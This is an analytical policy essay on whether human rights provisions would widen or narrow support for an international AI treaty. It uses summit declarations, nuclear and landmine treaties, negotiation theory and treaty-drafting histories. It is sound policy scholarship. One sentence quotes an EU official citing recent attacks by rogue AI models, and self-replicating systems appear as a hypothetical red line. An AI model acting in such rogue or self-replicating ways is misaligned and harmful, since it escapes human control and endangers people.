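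China also accepted the Recommendation, and it still conducts mass surveillance. If governments that would obey a ban and governments that would ignore it both vote yes, we can't use the vote to distinguish them. A non-binding text can still matter later, because a local campaign can quote it to its own government. But a commitment is stronger evidence when a government gives something up to make it, for example by changing its police law, admitting inspectors or ratifying a treaty that its courts will apply.

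Governments can agree to a treaty long before they ratify it, as happened with data protection in Africa. In 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on personal data, cybersecurity and electronic commerce, but it did not get the 15 ratifications it needed until 2023. The delay may have had causes other than opposition to privacy, since the treaty also covered other subjects and many states had no data-protection authority to carry it out. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution calling for AI to respect the rights in the African Charter, but the Commission consists of independent experts, so the resolution does not commit governments.

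Brazil's Senate voted in December 2024 for a bill that would forbid public authorities to use social scoring and would restrict live facial recognition. The lower house still had to approve the bill, but it is better evidence than a UNESCO vote because it would bind Brazil's own officials. Brazil nevertheless hosted the 2025 summit that produced the BRICS statement, which scores +2.0 in the mapping, and then became a founding member of WAICO. A country can evidently move towards strict rights rules at home while its diplomats emphasise sovereignty and development abroad. Brazil might welcome a rights provision in a treaty, but its domestic bill does not show that it would insist on one.

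Some other Latin American governments have shown interest in binding rules. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, while no African government did. This suggests that rights provisions might attract more support in Latin America than in Africa, though the Council of Europe controlled who could take part and already had ties with some of the Latin American states.

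Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had never joined a debate on AI before, Berliner Zeitung reports. Their participation addresses the problem, described in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), that only a few states take part continuously in the main international talks.

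The newcomers did not turn the meeting into a negotiation on rights bans. The main concern in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) is that most countries depend on American or Chinese technology that they neither develop nor control. The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines.

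Developing countries raised the question of power again at the UN in New York in September. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that these countries must not be "mere users" of other countries' technology or simply receive standards they had little part in writing. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the General Assembly's debate that month. He said 128 delegations had raised AI and that many had asked who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risk and who answers for harm.

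Wagner's complaint is about who writes the rules, although a rights advocate could reasonably read those questions as support for accountability. A surveillance ban drafted without developing countries would not meet that complaint, but a treaty limited to catastrophic risk could, by giving them votes on its governing body.

Civil-society writers from Asia connect rights and development more directly. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that states cannot protect rights without trained regulators, judges and auditors, and give the example of a procurement office that cannot assess whether an algorithm is biased. A ban on social scoring would have little effect in a country without this expertise, because officials might not recognise a prohibited system when a company sold them one. A development provision that funded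 auditors would help make the ban work, so it would be substantively linked to the rights provision.

Bąk and colleagues also say that policymakers in their region have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. This somewhat supports the view that a treaty also needs to address more familiar problems. But their priority is the means to govern AI, and a government could agree with them about training judges while still wanting to keep its surveillance cameras.

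### Access in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a different way to win developing countries' support, and Dwan says some of them had it in mind. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

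Nearly every state joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty therefore shows that an agreement on catastrophic risk can win wide participation in the Global South without human rights provisions. It is harder to say how much the offer of technology contributed, because many members could not have built a bomb anyway, some had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and both superpowers urged others to join.

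Many developing countries complain that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five still have nuclear arsenals. In 2017, 122 states, most of them from the Global South, voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

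The promise of technology also caused resentment. Supplier countries tightened their export controls in the 1970s, and many non-aligned states saw this as withholding what the treaty had promised. The suppliers had a serious reason, because in 1974 India had tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from a central restriction on nuclear trade, although India had never joined the treaty. States that had given up nuclear weapons could fairly ask why a state that had kept them was getting a benefit meant for members.

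Suppliers that promised computing power under an AI treaty would have reason to withhold it, because computing power that helps a university study crop disease can also help someone train a dangerous model. The treaty might also impose restraint immediately and leave the benefits for later, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it set no deadline for disarmament. Developing countries could protect themselves by asking for amounts and dates in the text, and by making their own duties begin only when the money or equipment arrives.

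Current offers do not provide that security. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for an AI capacity fund, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. Participants there have also so far only proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-backed training network already has 27 centres in five regions. The network may be valuable, but a government that can already use it has no reason to accept new limits in return.

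How much a treaty would have to offer developing countries depends on how much restraint it requires of them. Few are close to building a frontier model, so a limit on such models would mean little immediate sacrifice for most of them. They might have to inspect data centres, refuse to host an unlicensed laboratory or stop buying uncertified systems. A modest development provision could be enough to compensate them, as it was for group D in the earlier example.

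Competition between suppliers makes the bargain harder to strike. A government that can download an open-weight Chinese model and send its officials to courses in Shanghai has little reason to sign a treaty for access to another model. A treaty could still offer what a download does not, such as chips, electricity, or laboratories that test models in local languages.

There is better evidence that this kind of exchange would bring governments in than that rights bans would, because many governments have asked for access. They would not accept unlimited restraint in return, and a government that doubted the promises might prefer to stay outside the agreement.

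### Legitimacy and what would count as evidence

Supporters of rights provisions also argue that the bans would give a treaty legitimacy, and that this would lead governments to ratify it even if they did not want the bans themselves. Legitimacy here means the belief among those affected by an institution that it has the right to make rules. As with fairness, citizens and their governments may disagree about which treaties deserve it.

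The argument works only if citizens' opinion changes what their government does. Natorski finds that AI diplomacy includes companies and civil-society groups, but that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments. A campaign can bring many supporters to a conference and still fail to persuade the foreign ministry or the parliament that must approve a treaty.

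The campaign against landmines shows that rights provisions and Global South participation can go together. Activists helped bring about the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it, including many in the Global South. But countries such as Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique already had a strong reason to support the ban, because mines were killing their people. The number of ratifications alone does not show how many the campaign produced.

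If activists campaign in countries where they expect to succeed, a campaign can appear to increase ratification even when it has no effect. Suppose that civil-society groups campaign for an AI treaty in 20 countries and 14 of them ratify it, while only 8 of 20 similar countries without a campaign do. Suppose also that 10 of the 14 governments had promised to ratify before the campaign began, and that none of the governments in the other group had. Among the undecided governments, 4 of 10 ratify with a campaign and 8 of 20 without one, which is 40% in both groups.

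A convincing study would therefore record each government's position before the campaign and follow the ones that were reluctant or undecided. It would also have to control for democracy, since democratic governments may be both more tolerant of activists and more willing to ratify. Parliamentary debates could show whether members changed their minds because voters pressured them.

Even then, the study would show only that campaigning works. To attribute the effect to the rights provisions, researchers would need to know whether the same groups would have campaigned as hard for a treaty without those provisions. A minister's explanation of the government's decision could help in an individual case, especially if the government had rejected an earlier draft because it lacked a surveillance ban. In the statements from Bridgetown and New York quoted above, leaders from the Global South ask for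 computing power, liability for AI companies and a role in writing the rules. None of them makes support for catastrophic-risk limits conditional on a ban on social scoring or mass surveillance.

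## Whether rights provisions drive away the states that build frontier AI

A treaty could attract every government in the Global South and still do little to prevent a catastrophe if the states whose laboratories build the most powerful models stayed out, because its limits on frontier AI would not bind them.

### Why the number of signatories can mislead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two states host frontier laboratories and that each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. If the treaty's limits cut a member's chance to 0.2%, the combined risk is about 0.4% a year if both states join and about 1.2% if only one does. If 150 other states join but neither of these two does, the risk stays at about 2%.

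A surveillance ban, by contrast, would protect more people with each state that joined. The United States and China have a little over a fifth of the world's people, so a ban that every other state kept would protect nearly four-fifths. The real figure would be lower, since the governments keenest on surveillance would probably be the last to join.

The figure of 1.2% may also be too optimistic, because the absence of one essential state can lead the other to leave. A state that limits its own laboratories while its rival does not will face complaints from its companies and generals.

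A state can also be essential because it supplies the hardware that laboratories need. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips that train frontier models, using Dutch lithography machines, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Governments that control these supplies could hinder a laboratory outside the treaty. They would struggle to do this to the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and much of the equipment contains American technology. China is building its own supply chain, partly because the United States has already tried to cut off its access to chips and equipment. So for now, limits on frontier AI need at least the United States and China to take part.

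### Treaties without the main military powers

The 1997 Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines shows how much a treaty can achieve without the strongest military powers. The Clinton administration wanted to keep mines on the Korean peninsula and in certain anti-tank systems. The other negotiators refused, and the United States did not join. Neither did Russia, China, India or Pakistan.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in these weapons has almost disappeared. Even the United States made no new anti-personnel mines for more than two decades after 1997. The ban achieved this much because most of its benefit is local. When Mozambique clears a field, farmers there can use it even if Russia keeps its mines.

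The Mine Ban Convention did not stop Russia from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, although Ukraine was a member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. All five are close to a powerful non-member. Under a treaty on frontier AI, every member would be in their position, because a dangerous system built in a non-member state could reach any country.

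The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, has changed less. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and no state has dismantled a warhead under it. Almost all its members had promised long before to do without nuclear weapons. The treaty does oblige them to help victims of nuclear use and testing, and it gives campaigners an argument for persuading banks to stop financing weapons makers. It may also strengthen the taboo on using nuclear weapons, though that is hard to measure.

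The nuclear case also shows that states can refuse a treaty for reasons other than its humanitarian provisions. The United States and Britain attended a 2014 conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, then boycotted the 2017 negotiations on a ban. When other states adopted the treaty, the two governments and France said that it ignored the international security situation and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence. They objected to giving up the weapons, so deleting the clauses on victims would not have persuaded them to join.

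### Who signed the AI summit declarations

Four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 produced declarations that governments could sign or refuse. Seoul also produced a ministerial statement with more signatories, but the table leaves it out.

| Declaration | Scope | Language on rights | Binding | Signatories | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety, especially of frontier models | Lists human rights among the issues to address | No | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
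| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Human rights and democratic values | No | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, sustainability, jobs and trust | Human rights law and gender equality | No | About 60 states, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, growth, skills and trust | Little; more emphasis on access and sovereignty | No | About 90 states and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

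China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, although both mention human rights. The one exception was Seoul, where it signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The declaration came out of a small leaders' session that China did not attend. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day, but it gave no detailed public reason for not signing.

The phrase "democratic values" in the Seoul text probably isn't a sufficient explanation. In 2019 the G20, a forum of large economies, endorsed AI principles that asked developers and users of AI to respect human rights and democratic values, and both China and the first Trump administration accepted them.

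A government spokesman said Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which is close to a complaint that the text was too weak on catastrophic risk. The United States did not give a comparable explanation of its objections to the text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that AI must stay free of ideological bias.

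The United States refused to sign the Paris text, which referred to gender equality and human rights law, and a year later signed the New Delhi text, which had little of either. The rights provisions may explain the difference, but Paris also gave more space to the environment and to global governance, and the two hosts had different relations with Washington. At New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government then signed the declaration, presumably because it did not consider the text a form of global governance.

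The comparison with the earlier summits is less reliable, because the American government changed in January 2025. President Biden's administration signed both the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and in September 2024 signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that ratify it. The United States has not ratified it. Britain also changed government, in July 2024. The four declarations differ in at least four ways, so nobody can isolate the effect of the rights language. All four were also voluntary, so governments gave up little by signing. A government that accepts "human rights" in a declaration might still leave negotiations over a surveillance ban that inspectors would check.

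### The Carolina Principles

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). The principles encourage governments to fund research, speed up commercialisation and apply existing sector-specific rules where appropriate. Under the principles, new regulation should cover only problems that existing law cannot handle, and governments should consider what they lose by adopting a technology late.

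The document contains no limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, and it does not mention human rights. It does say that its principles uphold members' commitments to "fundamental freedoms", and it asks governments to respect privacy and data-protection law when they share results from discontinued projects. It also calls on members to preserve national sovereignty. Alongside the principles, ministers agreed a longer statement, published the same day (G20, 2026), that also refers to fundamental freedoms, privacy and data protection. The statement does not use the words "human rights" either, but it is indirectly connected to them because it acknowledges the 2019 AI principles. Mehr News Agency's *اجماع کشورهای گروه ۲۰ بر سر تنظیمگری هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian news report, contrasts the agreement with the G20 leaders' declaration of 2023, which named human rights along with safety and human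 oversight.

American officials described the agreement as limiting new AI regulation more than its text does. Before the meeting, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Kratsios told delegates that signatories agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI, The Indian Express reported. Business Standard described the principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies. The principles do not rule out such bodies, and they expressly allow new rules to fill gaps. This looser wording may have made it easier for the European Union to agree. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said after the meeting that governments needed to work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models.

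*G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) calls the result a consensus, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that every G20 nation had endorsed the principles, which would include China and Russia. The statement was issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which may leave out South Africa, because Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite it to the 2026 G20. Kratsios also said that China had signed, though the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to reporters' questions.

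The agreement shows that the United States and China will both support an AI text with almost no rights content. But the ministers also left out catastrophic-risk limits, so the agreement is not evidence that leaving out rights makes those limits easier to obtain. The principles are voluntary and mostly recommend what governments eager for AI investment already want to do. As of late November, G20 leaders were due to consider them for formal adoption in Miami in mid-December.

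### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The day before he hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump welcomes Xi to Washington with lavish praise* (2026). The visit still produced a small agreement on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

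In September, US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026). Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore the mechanism, and that its scope was unclear.

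Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI and drugs. The White House had not released a readout when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after the meeting.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent made the more specific claim in a CNBC television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints this alongside the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of human control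 over AI generally and did not mention military decisions.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, when both governments said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" operations, and a drone strike on one vehicle might fall under the first description but not the second. A rule about human involvement overlaps with the rights objection to autonomous weapons, but nobody reported that either president justified it on those grounds.

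Other safeguards are known only from what officials and unnamed sources told reporters. Before the meeting, Bessent said that the two sides would discuss how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced models. VOA reports that people briefed on the preparations told Reuters the talks would also cover misuse. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation. Yet on the day of the meeting he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump's two statements are consistent if he would accept parallel national rules, or a bargain with Beijing, but no world body. They make US support unlikely for the treaty that the Global Call proposes, with or without rights provisions.

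Another reason for caution is that the two governments tend to describe the same meeting differently. After their summit in Beijing in May, both said they had agreed on "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it. They could also agree on "human control" while interpreting it differently.

### Tariffs and chips on the same agenda

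These AI understandings contain no rights bans, but they were negotiated alongside other issues. The September fact sheet also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints items on fentanyl chemicals, rare earths and two pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Bessent and He, who discussed the incident mechanism, also lead their governments' trade talks.

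It is harder to tell whether these issues were linked or only listed together. No published account reports that China accepted the incident channel in return for lower tariffs, or that either side would close the channel if the tariff deal failed. The discussion of AI continued after Shenzhen while the tariff cuts were still unfinished.

Chips are a more plausible bargaining tool, because China wants better ones and the United States can withhold them. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had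 probably made talks on AI safety less likely.

This complicates the argument that a narrow agenda makes agreement easy. Two states that both say they fear losing control of AI still had not got an incident channel working, even though no surveillance ban was under discussion. Distrust and competition were evidently enough to slow them down. Adding a surveillance ban would probably not have helped, but there was no deal on limits, so the meetings are no evidence that a ban would have wrecked one.

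### What China and the United States object to

When asked about a supply-chain declaration that the United States and nine partners had just signed, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity. She opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups, VOA reports. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance also calls for respect for national sovereignty and an equal right to develop the technology. Chinese officials give priority to subsistence and development among human rights and treat foreign criticism of their policing as interference in China's internal affairs, but they do not say that they reject human rights.

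From that position, a surveillance ban with international inspectors would let foreigners decide how China keeps public order. Beijing could add that its rules have restricted businesses' use of facial recognition since 2025, though a critic would answer that the state's own cameras are the main problem. China also distrusts some arguments about safety. Business Standard reports that in the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. Removing the rights provisions would therefore remove only one of Beijing's objections.

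In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that many international bodies promote burdensome rules and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In Paris, Vance also accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. The administration might therefore be glad to propose limits on Chinese surveillance, but it would be much less willing to accept inspectors who asked what American intelligence agencies do. It would probably dislike a treaty term on algorithmic discrimination even more, because it regards many such rules as ideological.

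The category "rights provisions" is therefore too broad to predict which states will leave. China would lose most from a surveillance ban, and the present American government would object most to rules on bias and disinformation, so a package containing all of them would give both essential states a reason to refuse. In the earlier four-party example, only B strongly disliked the rights bans, but here A would also have a serious objection, to a different clause.

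The United States can also use linkage against rights provisions. According to Business Standard, it has been using tariffs and other measures to press the EU to relax digital rules that large American technology companies dislike. If European governments demanded a rights clause in return for joining an AI treaty, Washington might have more to withhold than they would. American policy could change, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the president still decides what the United States negotiates.

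China and the United States have both joined human rights treaties while limiting how those treaties can be enforced against them. China joined the UN Convention against Torture but rejected the procedure that lets a committee investigate systematic torture. It signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified that treaty in 1992 but declared that its main provisions could not be enforced directly in American courts. If an AI treaty allowed similar exemptions, both states might accept its rights provisions while shielding their police and intelligence agencies from enforcement. The provisions would then not drive either state away, but they would do little for people living in those countries.

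A treaty that forbade exemptions would be a harder test of whether rights provisions drive these states away. The clearest evidence would come from other governments trying to add a surveillance ban to a draft whose catastrophic-risk limits the United States and China had already accepted. No such draft existed in late November 2026, because the two countries had not agreed on the limits.

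## Whether a broader agenda weakens the text

A government that dislikes part of a proposed treaty can stay in the talks and ask for weaker wording. Sceptics of a combined AI treaty expect each added subject to prompt more such requests. They can cite a well-known theory that the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal published in a 1980 book about north-east Atlantic fisheries.

### Underdal's law

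Under Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, collective action is limited to "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law applies only if international rules depend on the agreement of all the significant parties and those parties consider each regulation "only on its own merits".

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) identifies three assumptions behind the law: that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, that states choose between options by comparing their expected consequences, and that each state cares only about its own payoff. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or pressure sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In 1998 he also narrowed the law so that only states essential to an agreement have a real veto. Even a superpower may lack one, since the Kyoto Protocol took effect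 after the United States had rejected it.

Sceptics also need a definition of "ambitious". Hovi and Sprinz count a programme as more ambitious if it involves more cooperation, which can mean more parties, more issues, stricter rules or a stronger international body. By this definition, a treaty on surveillance and self-replication is more ambitious than an equally strict treaty on self-replication alone. But if the broader treaty has looser rules, the definition gives no way to rank the two.

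The condition about merits is a bigger problem for the sceptics. Once governments link two issues, a state may accept a rule it dislikes to get one it wants, so it no longer judges either rule only on its merits. The law could still apply to the package as a whole, but adding an issue can then raise or lower the enthusiasm of whichever party is least enthusiastic. In the earlier four-party example, D is the least enthusiastic about the catastrophic-risk limits alone, with a loss of 1. Adding development provisions makes C the least enthusiastic, with a gain of 1. Adding full rights bans instead makes B the least enthusiastic, with a loss of 2. The law therefore doesn't predict whether a new issue will weaken a package, because that depends on what the reluctant states think of the issue and on whether negotiators can dilute the disliked part without touching the rest.

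### Four limits of the law

Many international bodies decide by majority vote. The International Whaling Commission, for example, can amend its main rules with three-quarters of the votes. But governments often avoid voting even where they could. In figures that Hovi and Sprinz reproduce from a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those in actual use. Changing the rule can change the result. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every government had a veto. Governments agreed on an ambitious standard after they switched to majority voting, although other factors also helped.

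States negotiating an AI agreement under the UN General Assembly could also decide by vote. A majority could adopt a text over China's objections, but China would not have to ratify it. Majority voting would therefore help a surveillance ban much more than it would help limits on frontier AI, which need China's participation.

The law also assumes that each state acts alone if talks fail. But once a treaty exists, failure to agree on a change usually leaves it as it was, which helps its supporters. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could stop the others from lifting them.

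If an AI treaty contained a surveillance ban and required unanimity for amendments, a single committed government could protect the ban as long as the others stayed in the treaty. Sceptical governments might foresee this and resist harder at the start. The same rule could also weaken the limits on frontier AI, because a state that profited from an outdated computing-power threshold could block the update. If the ban had a sunset clause, governments reluctant to keep it would regain the advantage.

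Unanimity does not always favour the least ambitious option. At the European Union's treaty talks of 1996 and 1997, Britain proposed limiting the powers of the European Court of Justice, which would have reduced cooperation below the level in the existing treaties. The proposal failed because it needed every government's support. Unanimity can also favour the broadest option if one state would accept nothing narrower. In the four-party example, D would veto the limits alone but gains 3 from the limits and development provisions together. If all four parties had to agree, the narrow treaty would fail and the broader one could pass.

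The order of votes can also decide the outcome. Suppose a conference has two drafts, one requiring companies to test their models and a stricter one also requiring a licence. One state prefers the strict draft and another the mild one, but both would rather have either than no treaty. Whichever draft comes first, the state that prefers the other can reject it and wait for the one it wants. A chair could therefore get the stricter treaty by putting the mild draft to a vote first, without changing anyone's mind. This works only if the state that prefers the mild draft would in fact accept the strict one over no treaty, and if the conference cannot return to a draft it has rejected.

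### Whether more members mean weaker commitments

Adding issues may also weaken a text indirectly. If development provisions attract forty more governments, negotiators may have to soften the other rules to keep those governments' support.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, recommend starting with a few committed states and admitting others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with a simplified version of their model. Eleven states share a body of water, and each prefers a different pollution level, from 1 to 11. Those that join a treaty vote on a single level for all members. If all eleven join, the middle state decides the vote and the level is 6. If only the five that prefer the least pollution join, the level is 3. A sixth state could join later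 without weakening the rule, once its preferred level had fallen to 3.

Gilligan objects that most treaties do not give every member the same target. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, set different emission limits for different countries. A single target would also let the two cleanest members of the small group pollute more than before and still comply.

In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate target for each member. Without a treaty, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 and a fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6. If all five sign, the total falls to about 2.2. The heavy polluter has to cut only to 1.34, while three of the others cut to 0.11. If the four cleaner states exclude the heavy polluter, those three cut only to 0.33 and the total is about 3.5. The proposer can ask them for more in the larger treaty because they benefit from the heavy polluter's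 cut, so the model has no trade-off between participation and depth.

Gilligan's result assumes that a refusal by any invited state stops the treaty for that round. The heavy polluter signs because of this rule, though it would be better off if it could stay out and free-ride on the others' cuts. An AI treaty that took effect after a fixed number of ratifications would not put the same pressure on states to join.

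Different targets for different states could still help with some parts of an AI treaty. Poorer states could pay less towards inspections, or have longer to set up a testing laboratory. But a red line, such as a ban on building self-replicating systems, is by definition the same for every state, and Gilligan expects the trade-off to return when all states have the same target.

Research on trade suggests that timing also matters. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, on the world trade system, considers whether a trade-off could appear as a regime adds members, even if none existed at the start. By contrast, Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that a large founding group discourages deep cooperation in trade deals among several states because its preferences are more varied, but that follow-up agreements avoid this problem.

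### A test on 211 environmental treaties

The broadest test comes from Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* They read 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country and recorded whether each had certain features. They compared the number of ratifications by 2006, allowing for the treaty's age, its subject and whether it dealt with a global public good.

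| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---:|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not significant) |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Precise targets seem to discourage ratification, but the estimate is rough, with a standard error that implies a range from about 4% to 49% fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no clear effect, perhaps because many of them may exist only on paper, as Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge. A state that ignores a weak monitoring clause might still refuse inspectors who could enter a data centre.

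The figure for assistance to developing countries is too large to be the effect of adding a fund to an otherwise identical treaty. Governments probably write such clauses mainly into treaties they already expect most of the world to join. The result still fits governments' requests for access in AI diplomacy, and it suggests that a development provision could offset some of the reluctance that strict targets cause.

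The study does not settle the dispute over combined treaties, because the researchers did not record how many issues each treaty covered. They also counted every ratification equally, whether or not the ratifying state was essential to the treaty. They compared finished treaties, so their results cannot show what negotiators removed from earlier drafts.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

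The drafts of two recent treaties show what negotiators removed. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the UN Convention against Cybercrime combines police cooperation with human rights safeguards.

| Clause | Earlier draft or proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| AI convention: private companies | Same rules for public and private bodies | Each state applies the rules to companies or takes "other appropriate measures" |
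| AI convention: security | Excludes national defence | Also lets states exempt activities that protect national security |
| AI convention: bans | Consider a ban or moratorium on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban or moratorium |
| Cybercrime: offences | More than 30, including some related to extremism and terrorism | 11 |
| Cybercrime: suppression of rights | Iran proposes deleting a clause against using the treaty to suppress rights | Keeps the clause |

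The committee that prepared the AI convention made the suggestion about bans in December 2021. The January 2023 draft covered both companies and governments. According to press reports, the United States pressed during the talks for a treaty that would bind public bodies and let each state decide what to do about companies, while the European Commission resisted. By then, the drafting had moved to a group that only governments could attend, so civil-society organisations could not watch the bargaining over each clause.

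The United States took part as an observer and had no vote. It had influence because the other governments wanted the country with the largest AI companies in the treaty. The national security exemption had wider support, including in the European Union, which was writing a similar one into its own AI Act. The final text requires states to respect international law and their own democratic institutions in activities they exempt, but states can keep those activities outside the convention's procedures.

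The clause on companies is weak in a different way, because it lets members take on different commitments, rather as in Gilligan's model. The EU can apply the full rules to companies, and the United States can choose milder measures without forcing the EU to do the same. Under a single rule for all members, the Europeans would have had to give up either their preferred rule or the American signature.

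The convention takes effect after five states ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and none had done so by autumn 2025. The Europeans softened the text partly for the United States, which has signed but not ratified the convention and may never be bound by it.

The convention was devoted to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lost its strongest proposals even though the negotiators were not bargaining over catastrophic-risk limits. It is therefore not evidence that such limits weaken rights provisions.

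### The UN Cybercrime Convention

Russia proposed the UN cybercrime talks, and the General Assembly approved them in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Many opponents already belonged to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, and some feared that a UN version would help governments prosecute their critics. They joined the talks anyway and pressed for human rights safeguards.

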